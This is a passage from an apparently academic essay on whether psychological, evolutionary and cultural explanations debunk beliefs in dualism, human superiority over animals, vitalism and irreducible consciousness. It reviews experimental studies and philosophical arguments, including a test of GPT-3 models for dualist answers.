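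Forstmann and Burgmer's conclusion that adults are dualists at heart seems too strong. Only Bert, in the first row, has an average mental rating below the midpoint. In every other version, participants leaned toward thinking that the copy had the original's mental traits too. They were less sure about the mind than about the body, but that is much weaker than believing that minds are separate things.

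Some of the remaining doubt may be about who the copy is. Bert is one second old and has never met Jimmy's sister, so a strict physicalist could deny that Bert *remembers* her, even if his brain matches Jimmy's exactly. This would explain why the gap was wider when the hamsters had different names, and why it shrank when the machine put the original molecules back together. The researchers think the molecules mattered because people imagine the mind as an essence attached to the matter of a particular body, and their data fit either explanation.

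The task also cannot identify one kind of dualist. Some philosophers hold that experience is not physical, but that natural laws ensure any brain like yours produces experiences like yours. They would expect a perfect copy of a hamster to have the hamster's mental life, so they would answer as a physicalist would. Forstmann and Burgmer recognize this, and take their results as evidence of belief in something more like a soul. The hamster studies therefore provide little evidence about the problem intuitions, such as the intuition that no account of brain function would explain experience.

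### Does dualism come first and physicalism second?

If people start out as dualists and later learn to correct themselves, they should sound more dualist when they are too busy to make the correction. Forstmann and Burgmer tested this by asking 73 people to remember either "1234567" or "n63#m1Q" while they did the hamster task. The gap between Bert's physical and mental ratings was 0.90 points for those with the easy string and 1.77 for those with the hard one, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations.

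In two further studies, German students first wrote about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had served them well. The gap was larger after they wrote about intuition, at 3.46 points versus 1.99 in the first study (56 usable participants) and 3.39 versus 2.50 in the second (108). Writing about intuition did not change students' answers when researchers asked them directly how the mind relates to the body, and those answers were only weakly correlated with the size of the gap.

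Being busy can make people miss an implication, though, even if they hold no underlying belief that contradicts it. Getting from "every molecule is the same" to "so he fears the intern too" takes a little reasoning, and someone holding "n63#m1Q" in mind may not get that far. Even if dualism is an adult's first reaction, the adult may have learned it as a child, like reading. The result of the writing exercise also calls for some caution. Dolan (2026), in *New research challenges the idea that logical thinking diminishes religious belief*, reports that prompting people to think analytically does not appear to make them less religious. Religious belief is not the same as a rating of a hamster's memories, so this doesn't overturn the result, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment.

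Cruz and Mata (2026), in *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain*, found a similar effect of speed, but only for some mental states. People who judged quickly tended to attribute falling in love to the soul or spirit, while people who judged slowly tended to attribute it to the brain. Speed made no difference for reading a map. In general, the more a mental state involved vivid inner feeling, the more people attributed it to the soul and the less they expected science to explain it.

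This difference between how people think of falling in love and reading a map counts against the theory that dualism comes from a conflict between how we predict objects and how we predict agents. Both are equally part of an agent's mental life, so the conflict should affect both. The difference fits better with theories in which people are puzzled by felt experience itself. But it doesn't show that the puzzlement is inborn, because people also grow up with songs and stories that place love, but not map reading, in the soul.

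### Mary's brain scan

Berent, who helped develop the clash theory, has found what looks like the opposite pattern to Cruz and Mata's. She asks people which mental states would show up in a scan of someone's brain. They judge thoughts, such as knowing right from wrong, less likely to show up than emotions or actions. In one group of 20, participants said 58% of the emotions and actions would show up, but only 34% of the thoughts. On this evidence, people see thoughts as the least bodily part of the mind, whereas in Cruz and Mata's research they see the most strongly felt states that way.

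The two methods use different questions, which may explain the conflict. People could think that love comes from the soul and also that it activates the brain. But if all humans inherited a single line between mind and body, both methods should find it in roughly the same place.

Berent uses the brain-scan question to test intuitions about consciousness. In a well-known thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows everything about how the brain processes color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Then she leaves the room and sees a red rose. Many philosophers feel that she gains something new, and some conclude that experience must be more than the physical facts she already knew.

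In one experiment in *Consciousness isn't "hard"—it's human psychology that makes it so!* (Berent, 2024), 57 people compared Mary with Susan, an artist who has a superb feel for color and learns the science of it for the first time. Participants thought that seeing the rose would transform Mary and show up in her brain. They thought neither of these things about Susan's new knowledge. In a second experiment, with 29 people, Mary saw the rose either normally or too briefly to be aware of it. Participants rated the conscious sight as more transformative and more likely to show up in her brain. In both experiments, people who found the experience more transformative also tended to think it was more bodily.

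Berent contrasts the Mary case with zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but feel nothing. To people who can imagine zombies, consciousness seems separate from the body, but in Mary's case it seems to be part of the body. Berent argues that consciousness can't have changed between the two stories, so the intuitions must come from psychological biases and can't be trusted to show what consciousness is. Her paper reports experiments on the Mary case but relies on argument for zombies.

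The two intuitions may not conflict. Dualists accept that a person's brain responds when the person sees a rose, and most would expect a scanner to detect the response. To contradict the zombie intuition, participants would have to say that Mary's experience is *nothing more* than what the scanner detects, and Berent did not ask them that. The experiments do give evidence against the claim that people find Mary's experience important because it seems to them unconnected with her body.

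These studies also can't show that the biases are inborn. Berent's better evidence is that autistic people, who on average find it harder to read other minds, give less dualist answers than other people. We would expect this if dualism grows out of an evolved ability to read minds. But people who are less attuned to other minds might also pick up less from how others talk about minds, so learning could produce the same difference.

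### What happens when grandmother dies

In experiments on beliefs about death, participants hear that someone has died, then say which of that person's abilities continue. In one study, Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund told children about a mouse that an alligator had eaten. The children were more likely to say that the dead mouse still had emotions, such as fear, than that it was still hungry. Researchers have often taken this pattern as evidence that people are natural dualists.

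The pattern can appear even if hardly anyone believes that the mind survives death. Suppose 90 people out of 100 say that everything stops at death, and the other 10 say that only love goes on. The group as a whole then rates love as more likely to continue than hunger.

In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues studied six populations, including non-Western societies with varied beliefs. Participants thought knowledge and desires were more likely than bodily states to continue after death, but in every population, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers. The researchers propose that the natural default is "intuitive materialism", the judgment that mental states end when the body dies, and that evolved human psychology makes dualism possible but not the default.

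A much larger study also found that people are more likely to think mental states continue after death than bodily ones. In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues told 10,195 adults in 24 countries about Bill, whose grandmother has just died. On average, participants said yes to 47.4% of the questions about her mental states, such as whether she still loves Bill, and to 16.1% of those about her bodily states, such as whether she can still be hungry. The average was higher for mental states in every country. Yet in all but China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore, the most common response was that nothing continues.

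The same study provides evidence about whether the intuition came before the doctrine. If people first feel that minds survive and religions build on that feeling, many people should have the feeling without the doctrine. But only 5.8% of participants rejected life after death yet said that some of the grandmother's states continued, while 19.4% believed in life after death at least somewhat and said that none did. Participants were also about ten percentage points more likely to say that a state continued when the story had a priest tell Bill that the grandmother was with God than when it had a doctor tell him that she was dead.

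The answers are hard to interpret, however. Someone who says that Bill's grandmother still loves him may only be refusing to say that she has stopped. *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries*, which uses survey data from 202,898 people, reports that belief in an afterlife ranges from 95% in Indonesia to 21% in Japan. Yet 75% of the Japanese participants in the grandmother study said that she still loved Bill. A defender of inborn dualism could say that the intuition persists where religion is weak. The Japanese participants could equally have been speaking tenderly about the dead, or drawing on a tradition of honoring ancestors that they don't think of as belief in an afterlife. The samples also differed, because the survey's was nationally representative and the grandmother study's came from an online panel.

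Hoogeveen and colleagues studied only adults, who might have started as dualists and learned otherwise at school, so studies of children offer more direct evidence. In *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, Shtulman (2022) reviews studies in which children say that all of a person's abilities stop at death, and accept life after death only later, if the people around them believe in it. Young children are also as likely to say that God eats and grows as that God thinks. They typically draw God as an ordinary man, whereas adolescents may draw a cross or a beam of light. Shtulman concludes that people must learn to think of a mind without a body.

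The drawings are weaker evidence than the answers about death. A child who draws God with a body may have seen pictures of God, and could still believe that a mind can exist without its body. The evidence from other societies is also mixed. Chudek (2014) found that people in Fiji with more Western education gave fewer dualist answers. A model in which dualism appears early and everywhere fitted the data far better than one in which people gradually acquire it through contact with Western culture. This is evidence against dualism having spread from the West, although Fijian children could have learned it from Fijian adults.

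### Could someone learn dualism without any inborn bias?

Researchers can't raise a child who lacks the mental abilities that humans inherit, so Berent and Sansiveri (2024), in *Davinci the Dualist*, instead tested two older OpenAI language models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These models learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing and have no built-in separate systems for understanding objects and minds. If they show a dualist bias, then such a bias can be learned from experience.

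The researchers asked each model whether 80 mental states, 40 thoughts and 40 emotions or actions, would show up in a brain scan. With one wording, GPT-3's average probability of a yes was 0.54 for thoughts and 0.63 for the other states, a smaller difference than people show. GPT-3.5's figures were 0.05 and 0.88, but much of that difference came from the label "thought" in the question. When the researchers described each state without labeling it, the figures were 0.68 and 0.88. With another wording, GPT-3.5 answered no for every state. It also answered no every time they asked whether a state would continue after death.

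The results show that a learner can pick up at least part of the human pattern from text. Berent and Sansiveri stress that they do not show that children learn it that way. A child hears far fewer words than a language model trains on, and also learns by seeing and touching. Moreover, if people were born dualists, they would write like dualists, and a program trained on their writing would pick up the bias from them. The experiment therefore removes one argument for inborn dualism, that nobody could acquire it by learning alone, but does not refute the others.

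Inheritance and learning can also work together. Many young songbirds need both an inborn readiness to learn and an adult's song to copy. Nettle, in *Innateness is for animals*, goes further and suggests that the contrast between innate and learned is itself a folk distinction, rooted in the different ways we think about animals and people. A debunker needs to know which part of the belief each process supplies. Humans may inherit a readiness to think about minds in terms of desires and beliefs, and learn from their society that these belong to a soul.

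### One human or ten pigs

There is less evidence that people are born believing in human superiority. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, by Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom (2021), reports two studies with 622 participants, some of them adults and the rest children aged five to nine. Participants chose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs, with varying numbers of each. The children often saved several dogs over one human, and many valued one dog's life as much as one human's. They cared less about pigs, but most still chose ten pigs over one person. Adults put humans first much more consistently. The researchers think that people probably learn from their society that humans matter far more than animals.

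The dilemmas can show that children do not start with the adult ranking, but a ranking that appears late could still be inborn, just as beards are inborn but grow only after puberty begins. To show where the ranking comes from, researchers would have to compare societies that treat animals differently. The children also valued dogs above pigs, so they may have been choosing the animals they knew and loved rather than applying a principle of equality that adults later lose.

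*Anthropocentrism is not the first step in children's reasoning about the natural world* (Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin, 2010) examines a different kind of human-centeredness. Earlier researchers had taught children that a person or an animal had some unfamiliar substance inside, then asked which other living things had it too. Young city children were more likely to extend the fact from people to dogs than from dogs to people, as though humans were the standard example of a living thing. Psychologists had supposed that all children begin this way. Herrmann and her colleagues made the task simple enough for three-year-olds and found that they showed no such preference. Five-year-olds from the same kind of urban background did, so city children apparently acquire it between those ages, perhaps because they meet many more people than animals.

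Treating humans as the standard example for biology is different from thinking that they matter more, so neither study confirms the other. But both pose a problem for evolutionary attempts to debunk belief in human superiority. Street, for example, used the judgment that killing a human is far worse than killing an animal to illustrate what we would expect selection to produce. Selection could still have given people a tendency to favor those they know and depend on, who are mostly human. But a five-year-old who chooses to save ten pigs over a human stranger does not seem to have inherited a specific belief that humans are superior.

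### When the source is culture

If people learn to believe that humans have souls, or that humans matter far more than animals, the evolutionary argument loses its premise that evolution caused these beliefs. A debunker can instead argue that people believe these things because their society taught them to.

Learning a belief from one's culture does not by itself discredit it. People correctly learn from parents and teachers that germs cause disease. Doctors would have given up the germ theory if washing their hands had done nothing to prevent infections, so they went on teaching it partly because it was true. Anyone who wants to debunk a belief by pointing to its cultural origin has to show that it faced no such check, and that society would have passed it on even if it had been false.

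Beliefs could plausibly spread through culture whether or not they are true. Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) describe a theory on which ideas of minds without bodies, such as ghosts, spread because they violate people's expectations about what a person is. People might also adopt a belief to impress others or to comfort the bereaved. These too are only hypotheses that need evidence. But the cultural debunker has one advantage, because historians and psychologists can study how a doctrine spreads, who teaches it and what happens to people who doubt it, while nobody can go back and watch selection acting on early humans.

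Differences between societies also give a cultural debunker an argument that isn't available when the whole species shares an intuition. An Indonesian who believes in an afterlife would quite probably not believe in one if they had grown up in Japan, much as Cohen discovered that philosophers' views depended on where they had studied. This dependence on upbringing gives the Indonesian believer and the Japanese skeptic equal reason to re-examine the grounds for their views.

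Self-interest is the obvious cultural explanation for the belief in human superiority. People who eat animals and make them work have a motive to teach their children that animals matter less, whether or not that is true. The philosopher René Descartes had arguments for his view that animals were machines without experience, but he also saw how it benefited people. In a letter that Mazor quotes, he says the view is less cruel to animals than respectful to people, because it clears people of any suspicion of crime when they kill or eat animals.

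A defender of human superiority could explain the same children's choices differently. Between five and adulthood, people learn that humans make plans decades ahead, keep promises and grieve for years, and perhaps these facts are good reasons to rank humans higher. In that case, children learn the evidence from their society, and their early willingness to save the pigs shows only that they hadn't learned it yet. Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations by following children over several years to see whether the ranking changes as they learn what animals can do or as they learn where meat comes from.

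## Do these explanations undermine the belief that humans and living things are special?

Some people suspect that humans rank animals low because they eat them, and philosophers have turned this suspicion into a formal argument. Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* uses it against speciesism, the belief that human interests matter more than the like interests of other animals. Two interests are alike when satisfying them would do equal good to the beings that have them. If a farmer and a pig have equally painful burns, a speciesist thinks relieving the farmer's is more important. Someone who thinks only that farmers usually have more to lose than pigs, because they have longer plans and closer friendships, is not a speciesist in this sense.

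### Caring about animals and eating them

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they believe. A smoker who knows that smoking is harmful can relieve it by quitting, or by deciding that everyone has to die of something. Jaquet thinks most meat-eaters are in a similar position. They believe that it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, that producing meat harms animals, and that they could live without it. They can resolve the conflict by giving up meat or by deciding that animals don't matter much. His argument runs:

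1. People's attempts to reduce this dissonance explain their belief that human interests matter more than the like interests of animals.
2. Reducing dissonance is an off-track process.
3. Therefore the belief is unjustified.

The evidence for the first premise comes from experiments that make the conflict harder to ignore. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) had participants eat either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate beef then felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave a cow a lower moral status. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues showed people a picture of a lamb or a cow and said either that it would spend its time eating grass or that it would go to an abattoir. People who read about the abattoir thought the animal had less of a mind. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated this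 research in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* and again found support for the idea, though some results were weaker than the original ones.

These results mostly concern how much of a mind people think a cow has. If a cow could hardly suffer, its interests would be smaller than a human's, and nobody would need to discount them. Jaquet and his colleague Florian Cova therefore tested the ranking of human interests above animals' interests in three online studies. Participants reported how often they ate meat. Some then read a passage that stressed the harm meat does to animals, while others read one that didn't, such as one on the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. All rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), for example that human interests should always come first when they conflict with animals' interests.

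In all three studies, meat-eaters who had read about the harm agreed more strongly that humans come first. If people were simply weighing the evidence, a reason to care about animals should have made them agree less. But some participants may just have been reacting against being lectured.

Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, think these studies explain much less than Jaquet needs. Average scores ranged from 3.6 to 3.8 for people who had not read about the harm and from 3.8 to 4.2 for those who had, so the passage added a few tenths of a point to scores already slightly above the midpoint of 3.5. They propose that people already believe, for some other reason, that humans matter more, and that dissonance only strengthens the belief.

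Jaquet anticipated this objection. The comparison group also ate meat, so he thinks they were already experiencing dissonance, and the passage only increased it. He also points to the 81 vegetarians who took part, whose average answer was "rather disagree". But people may become vegetarians because they already think animals matter. Hill and Bertrand add that someone can disagree that human interests should *always* come first and still think they usually should.

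They compare the studies with an imaginary survey from before the American Civil War, in which slave owners mostly agree that white people's interests should always come first and people who own no slaves "rather disagree". The second group would still be racist, so the survey might show that owning slaves made racism worse, but not that it was the main cause.

Two further findings suggest that dissonance is a minor cause. Among the roughly 1,500 meat-eaters in Jaquet's studies, those who ate meat more often agreed more with the speciesist statements, but the correlation was only 0.17, so how often people ate meat accounts for about 3% of the variation in their scores. People who would never eat a dog also rank dogs far below humans. In the research that Kahane and Caviola reviewed, most adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs, and even more chose the human over 100 pigs. Meat-eating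 may explain the difference between dogs and pigs, but the low ranking of dogs seems to need another explanation. Jaquet could answer that people adopt a general rule to excuse eating pigs and then apply it to dogs. Researchers could test this in communities that have eaten no meat for generations.

Jaquet also claims, more modestly, that even a partial influence weakens the belief to some extent. The experiments support this claim but nothing stronger. Hill and Bertrand reply that off-track processes have some influence on nearly every belief, so a debunker has to show that the other cause is off track too.

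### Animals as outsiders

Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, proposes a candidate for that other cause. Tribalism is the tendency to favor members of one's own group and to believe that outsiders matter less. He argues as follows:

1. Tribalism largely shapes the belief that human interests matter more than the like interests of animals.
2. Tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.
3. Therefore the belief is unjustified, to the extent that it depends on tribalism.

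People favor their own group even when the grouping is arbitrary. In a 1973 experiment, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel divided participants into two groups, told them the division was random, and had them allocate money to one another. Participants favored their own group, and would even accept less money for it to keep it further ahead of the other group.

Jaquet thinks people treat animals as one more group of outsiders. He cites six studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues. In one, British participants matching names with words paired animal words such as "wild" with French names more often than with English names. Other researchers have found that people feel more empathy for abused animals the more closely the animals are related to humans. People who agree with speciesist statements are also more likely to hold racist, sexist and homophobic views, which suggests that these attitudes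 have a common source.

Jaquet gives two reasons for the second premise. The first is evolutionary. For at least 50,000 years, humans lived in tribes of a few thousand people, too many for everyone to know everyone else. A disposition to trust insiders and discount outsiders would have helped people in those conditions whether or not outsiders really mattered less. The second reason, which doesn't depend on this history, is that tribalism now leads some people to believe that members of other races matter less, and it distorts their judgments of fact. In one American study, applicants with typically white names received 50% more invitations to interviews than equally qualified applicants with typically black names.

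A critic could object that favoring insiders also produces beliefs most people want to keep, such as the belief that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Jaquet answers that those beliefs probably come from separate mechanisms for helping relatives and friends, and that they might be unjustified too.

The second premise is stronger than the first. The name-matching study shows that people associate foreigners with animals, but not that they rank animals low because they think of them as foreigners. Jaquet also says that infants already favor their own group and that young children everywhere separate humans from animals. If these tendencies explain why adults put humans first, young children should do so just as firmly. They don't, even when told that the animals are exactly as smart as the humans (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025, *Becoming Speciesist*). Jaquet could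 say that children have yet to learn that humanity is the group that counts, but then culture would explain much of what he attributes to tribalism.

### A belief surer than any argument against it

Some philosophers think nobody needs to answer arguments like these. G. E. Moore responded to skeptics about the external world by holding up his hands. On a common interpretation, he was surer of having hands than of any premise in the skeptic's argument, so he could conclude that at least one premise was false without knowing which.

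*A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status of Those with Profound Intellectual Disability* (Curtis and Vehmas, 2016) applies this strategy to human worth. Curtis and Vehmas believe that all humans have an equal moral status, higher than that of any animal. But according to the most satisfying theory they know, a being's status depends on its own psychological properties, which implies that some disabled people have the same status as animals with similar abilities. They admit that they can't fully explain where this theory goes wrong, but they reject it because they are surer of their belief. To show how deep the belief goes, they imagine human steaks on sale in a supermarket, which would revolt almost everyone, whoever the meat came from.

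They concede that their defense would fail if people held the belief for bad psychological reasons. They doubt that anyone will show this, because the explanations critics had offered so far would discredit every other moral belief as well. They also suggest that the belief is so central to moral thought that people can't doubt it without doubting the rest. (Some defenders of consciousness likewise appeal to a certainty greater than that of any premise against them.)

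Jaquet (2023), in *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, replies that dissonance and tribalism are the kind of bad reasons Curtis and Vehmas had in mind. By analogy, if you learned that you had swallowed a pill that makes people certain they have hands, you could no longer use your certainty against the skeptic. He also denies that his explanations discredit all of morality, since moral judgment in general may be an application of reason, which evolved because it tracks truth. He borrows the philosopher Michael Huemer's comparison with eyes, which evolved to see things on Earth but can also see stars, even though our ancestors gained nothing from seeing them.

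Jaquet is right to ask where people's confidence comes from, since a defense that rests on confidence is only as good as the source of that confidence. But nobody knows how much of it comes from dissonance and tribalism, so it is unclear how much of it people should lose. Curtis and Vehmas claim both that all humans are equal and that humans rank above animals, and Jaquet disputes only the second claim. People can think more highly of pigs without thinking less of anyone with a disability. Revulsion at human steaks does little to defend the ranking, because a vegetarian who ranked pigs and people equally would feel it too.

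### How much of the belief survives

Jaquet thinks the two arguments are stronger together, and suggests subtracting from a person's confidence whatever each process adds to it. Suppose someone is 90% confident that human interests matter more, and 20 points of that come from dissonance and 30 from tribalism. They should then be only 40% confident. But nobody has measured these shares, and they may overlap. If dissonance works by making people think of animals as outsiders, all 20 of its points may be included in tribalism's 30, in which case the person should be 60% confident.

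Discounting the speciesist intuition also doesn't give anyone a reason to think that speciesism is false. Jaquet gets that reason from another common belief, that merely biological differences, such as skin color, don't affect how much someone's interests matter. No mental ability separates all humans from all animals, so he concludes that species is a merely biological difference too. Once the speciesist intuition is discounted, it no longer counts against this egalitarian belief. A defender of human superiority could reply that people formed the egalitarian belief by thinking about race and sex, and never meant it to cover species.

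Neither argument explains everything people mean when they say that humans matter more. Caviola and colleagues told 64 American adults a story in which a magical snowfall had made some humans and monkeys very smart and others much less so, though all felt pain equally. The adults then chose whom to save from a sinking boat. On a scale from −1 (always the human) to 1 (always the monkey), the average was −0.62 when both were very smart, but −0.16 when only the monkey was. So adults give weight to mental ability as well as to being human, and dissonance and tribalism were supposed to explain only the weight given to being human.

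Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, makes the related criticism that Jaquet often describes his target more broadly, as the belief that humans differ from animals in some way that matters morally. Even Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, accepts such differences. He thinks equal pains matter equally but death is a greater loss for a being aware of its own life over time. Hopster suggests that human lives may also be richer because each generation inherits the knowledge, art and institutions of earlier ones. A person can hold these views without any intuition that being human matters in itself.

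The arguments can weaken the belief that the farmer's burn matters more than the pig's equally painful one. Dissonance probably explains a small part of that belief. Tribalism could explain much more, but the evidence is largely that people treat animals and outsiders in similar ways.

### How biologists gave up the vital force

Vitalism is the view that living things depend on a special force or principle that ordinary matter lacks. Like speciesism, it sets some beings apart from the rest of the world. Hardly any biologist holds it now, but vitalists had evidence for it, because organisms did things that no machine or chemical reaction known at the time could do.

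Biologists and chemists explained these things one at a time. Louis Pasteur thought that only living yeast could turn sugar into alcohol. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast cells, pressed out the juice and added sugar. The juice fermented the sugar, although it contained no living cells. A few years earlier, the physiologist Max Rubner had found that the heat dogs gave off matched the energy in their food to within about 1%.

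The hardest case came from the biologist Hans Driesch, who in 1891 separated the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin embryo. Each cell grew into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch reasoned that cutting a machine in half could not produce two whole machines, so he concluded that something nonmechanical guided the embryo. Later biologists found that each cell carries a full set of genes and adjusts its development in response to signals from neighboring cells.

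None of this research explained why people had found vitalism attractive, but psychologists have since offered a partial explanation. In the 1990s, Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano found that Japanese six-year-olds often preferred vitalist explanations, such as that people eat because the stomach takes in vital power from food. A biologist who had known this in 1891 would have had reason to distrust a feeling that life needs a special force, but would still have had to explain why the experiment produced two whole larvae instead of two halves.

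An undercutting argument leaves people with whatever belief their remaining evidence supports. Vitalists would still have had their evidence from embryos, yeast and body heat. Only research on those subjects could remove that support, and some of the research was also evidence that vitalism was false. If a vital force had supplied energy, Rubner's dogs should have given off more heat than their food could account for. A vitalist could still propose a force that added no energy and had no other effect, but would then have no reason to believe in it.

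The same applies to souls. Someone who believes in souls because of an intuition may lose that reason when psychologists explain the intuition. But answering someone who thinks only a soul could remember or reason requires an account of how brains do these things.

### Wallace and Darwin on the human mind

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to believe that it could not have produced the human mind. In an 1870 essay, *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, he noted that people in what he considered primitive societies had brains nearly as large as those of European philosophers. He thought their way of life required a brain only slightly better than an ape's. Since an organ can't evolve by natural selection before it is useful, he concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

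In *Darwinism* (1889), Wallace argued that some new cause must have entered the world at three points: the origin of life, the origin of consciousness, and the appearance of humans' higher faculties, such as mathematical and musical ability.

Darwin was dismayed by this view. Before reading Wallace's first public statement of it, in 1869, he wrote that he hoped Wallace had not murdered their "child", the theory of natural selection. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was "one of degree and not of kind". Other animals show some memory, curiosity, affection and reasoning. He traced the moral sense to social instincts combined with growing intelligence, and music to courtship.

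Wallace underestimated how much the peoples he considered primitive needed their brains. Hunters and gatherers track animals from faint signs, learn the uses of hundreds of plants, and speak languages as complex as any other. Natural selection also doesn't have to favor each use of an ability separately. A brain that evolved for planning hunts and managing alliances could later do algebra, much as eyes, in Huemer's example, can see stars.

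Wallace believed that the human mind was special because he thought selection couldn't explain it. To answer him, Darwin had to explain the mind itself rather than Wallace's belief about it, just as Buchner had to explain fermentation. If Darwin was right, Wallace lost his reason for thinking that a higher intelligence had intervened. The human mind could still be important, since a difference of degree can matter a great deal, like the difference between a drizzle and a flood.

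### Is consciousness like life?

Many people now accept Darwin's account of reasoning and morality but think, as Wallace did, that consciousness is a separate problem. Dennett compared this view to vitalism. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), he imagined a vitalist who admits that biologists can explain growth, reproduction and self-repair, but insists that these are the easy problems and the hard problem is to explain life itself. This seems silly now, because there is nothing more to being alive than doing such things. Dennett thought the hard problem of consciousness would seem just as silly once scientists had explained everything brains do.

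Chalmers replies that the puzzle of life differs from the puzzle of consciousness. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could perform the functions of life, and their doubts ended when biologists found the mechanisms. Someone puzzled by consciousness can grant in advance that brain mechanisms explain how people tell colors apart, avoid hot stoves and talk about their feelings, and still ask why any of it feels like anything. According to Chalmers, life had no further feature of this kind to explain, except perhaps consciousness itself.

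The comparison holds for anything the mind does. A person who thinks that no physical system could remember a face or choose between two jobs is making the vitalists' mistake. The comparison also shows that being unable to imagine a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. Driesch was an able experimenter, but he was thinking of the machines he knew, none of which contained a full set of instructions in every part.

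The two sides disagree about whether experience is something more than what the mind does. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, even when they agree about everything viruses do, and most would say the answer depends on how one defines "alive". Whether fish feel pain doesn't seem to depend on a definition. Someone could know how a fish reacts to a hook and still wonder whether the hook hurts it. Chalmers would say this is because pain is more than what the fish does. Dennett would say that people once felt the same way about life and no longer do. The philosopher Brian Garrett argued in 2006 that Dennett's analogy has merit and should make people skeptical of arguments that consciousness is irreducible.

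The history of vitalism can't settle this, because each side interprets it according to its view of the disputed intuition. Chalmers relies on the intuition that an account of functions leaves something out, and Dennett expects that intuition to fade. Explaining the intuition matters more here than it did for vitalism, because vitalists could point to yeast, body heat and divided embryos. People who think experience is more than functions can point only to how it seems to them or, if they are right, to the experience itself.

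## How does the argument run against beliefs about consciousness?

When someone says "no account of my brain could explain why this hurts", activity in their brain triggers nerves, which make muscles contract and move their lips. Many philosophers accept causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If they are right, a neuroscientist who knew enough could explain the remark without mentioning that anything hurt.

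This gives debunkers an advantage that they lack elsewhere. To debunk belief in souls or in human superiority, they have to show that some particular cause, such as fear of death or the habit of eating meat, produced the belief. With consciousness, causal closure implies that there is a physical explanation of what people say, even if nobody has found it yet. Chalmers gives the argument in this form:

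1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation, they are not justified.
3. Therefore our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The second premise applies the principle behind the arguments about gods and morality: if a thing plays no part in explaining why people believe in it, the belief could be true only by luck.

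The argument is a bigger problem for some realists than for others. If pain is a brain process, an explanation that includes the process also includes pain, so it is not independent of pain. Chalmers therefore suggests that the argument may depend on the assumption that consciousness is more than a physical process. He also describes a narrower version, which applies only to the belief that consciousness can't be reduced to anything physical.

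### Explaining the intuitions without mentioning consciousness

Chalmers calls an explanation topic-neutral if it doesn't mention consciousness or related notions such as awareness and subjectivity. "People find consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling, and they have noticed" may be true, but it isn't topic-neutral, and anyone who offered it would still have to explain consciousness. The intuition must also be described in topic-neutral terms, because "Ana thinks her pain is hard to explain" mentions pain. Chalmers thinks it is enough to explain why Ana judges that she has special first-person knowledge of *something* that is hard to explain physically.

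Graziano's model of attention and Dennett's user illusion are both attempts at topic-neutral explanation. Chalmers combines ideas like theirs in his own sketch, which he develops partly by asking how an engineer would design a robot that can perceive, act and talk.

When the robot looks at a ripe tomato, it benefits from representing both the tomato and the fact that it is seeing one, for instance so that it can tell others how it knows the tomato is there. It therefore needs a model of its own states. The model leaves out the millions of operations that produce those states, because including them would serve no purpose.

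If you ask the robot why it thinks there is a tomato on the table, it can answer that it sees one. If you ask why it thinks it is seeing something, it can give no further reason, because it has no access to the process that put it in that state. It will treat its seeing something as a fact it simply knows.

The robot's vision also simplifies the tomato. The way a surface reflects light is physically complicated, so the robot records each color as a position on three scales, from red to green, from blue to yellow and from dark to bright. It doesn't connect these scales to size, shape or any other physical property, so redness will seem to it to be a simple quality unrelated to physics. The robot also simplifies its own relation to the tomato. The real relation involves light, sensors and a long chain of processing, but the robot models it as a single basic relation, which it might call "being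 aware of". When it examines itself, it finds that it is aware of redness, but it finds no mechanism in either the awareness or the redness. If it reasoned philosophically about this, it might conclude that no physical theory could explain its experience.

Chalmers's description doesn't settle whether the robot feels anything. A realist can accept it as an account of how real consciousness appears to the being that has it, and an illusionist as an account of how the illusion arises. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program, based partly on Chalmers's earlier work, whose reports about itself resemble human reports about consciousness in some respects. Chalmers observes that it is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious.

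Chalmers doesn't regard the sketch as a complete explanation. One difficulty is that it seems to apply equally well to beliefs. You know that you believe Canberra is in Australia without any access to the brain processes involved, yet hardly anyone finds this belief mysterious in the way that pain is. His best answer is that we seem to be directly acquainted with our experiences but not with our beliefs. But then we need to explain why experiences seem that way. Another difficulty is that people can easily accept that the redness they see isn't really in the tomato, but find it almost impossible to accept that their pain isn't really in them. The sketch treats both as useful simplifications, so it doesn't explain the difference.

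Because of these gaps, the sketch can't establish that consciousness has no part in producing the intuitions, so the debunker has to rely mainly on causal closure. Even a finished topic-neutral explanation wouldn't establish this. A programmer can explain why a chess program moved its queen without mentioning the transistors that produced the move. Consciousness might likewise help produce the intuitions, even if a topic-neutral explanation describes its role in other terms. Realists who think it does can reject the argument's first premise.

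### Does the argument need natural selection?

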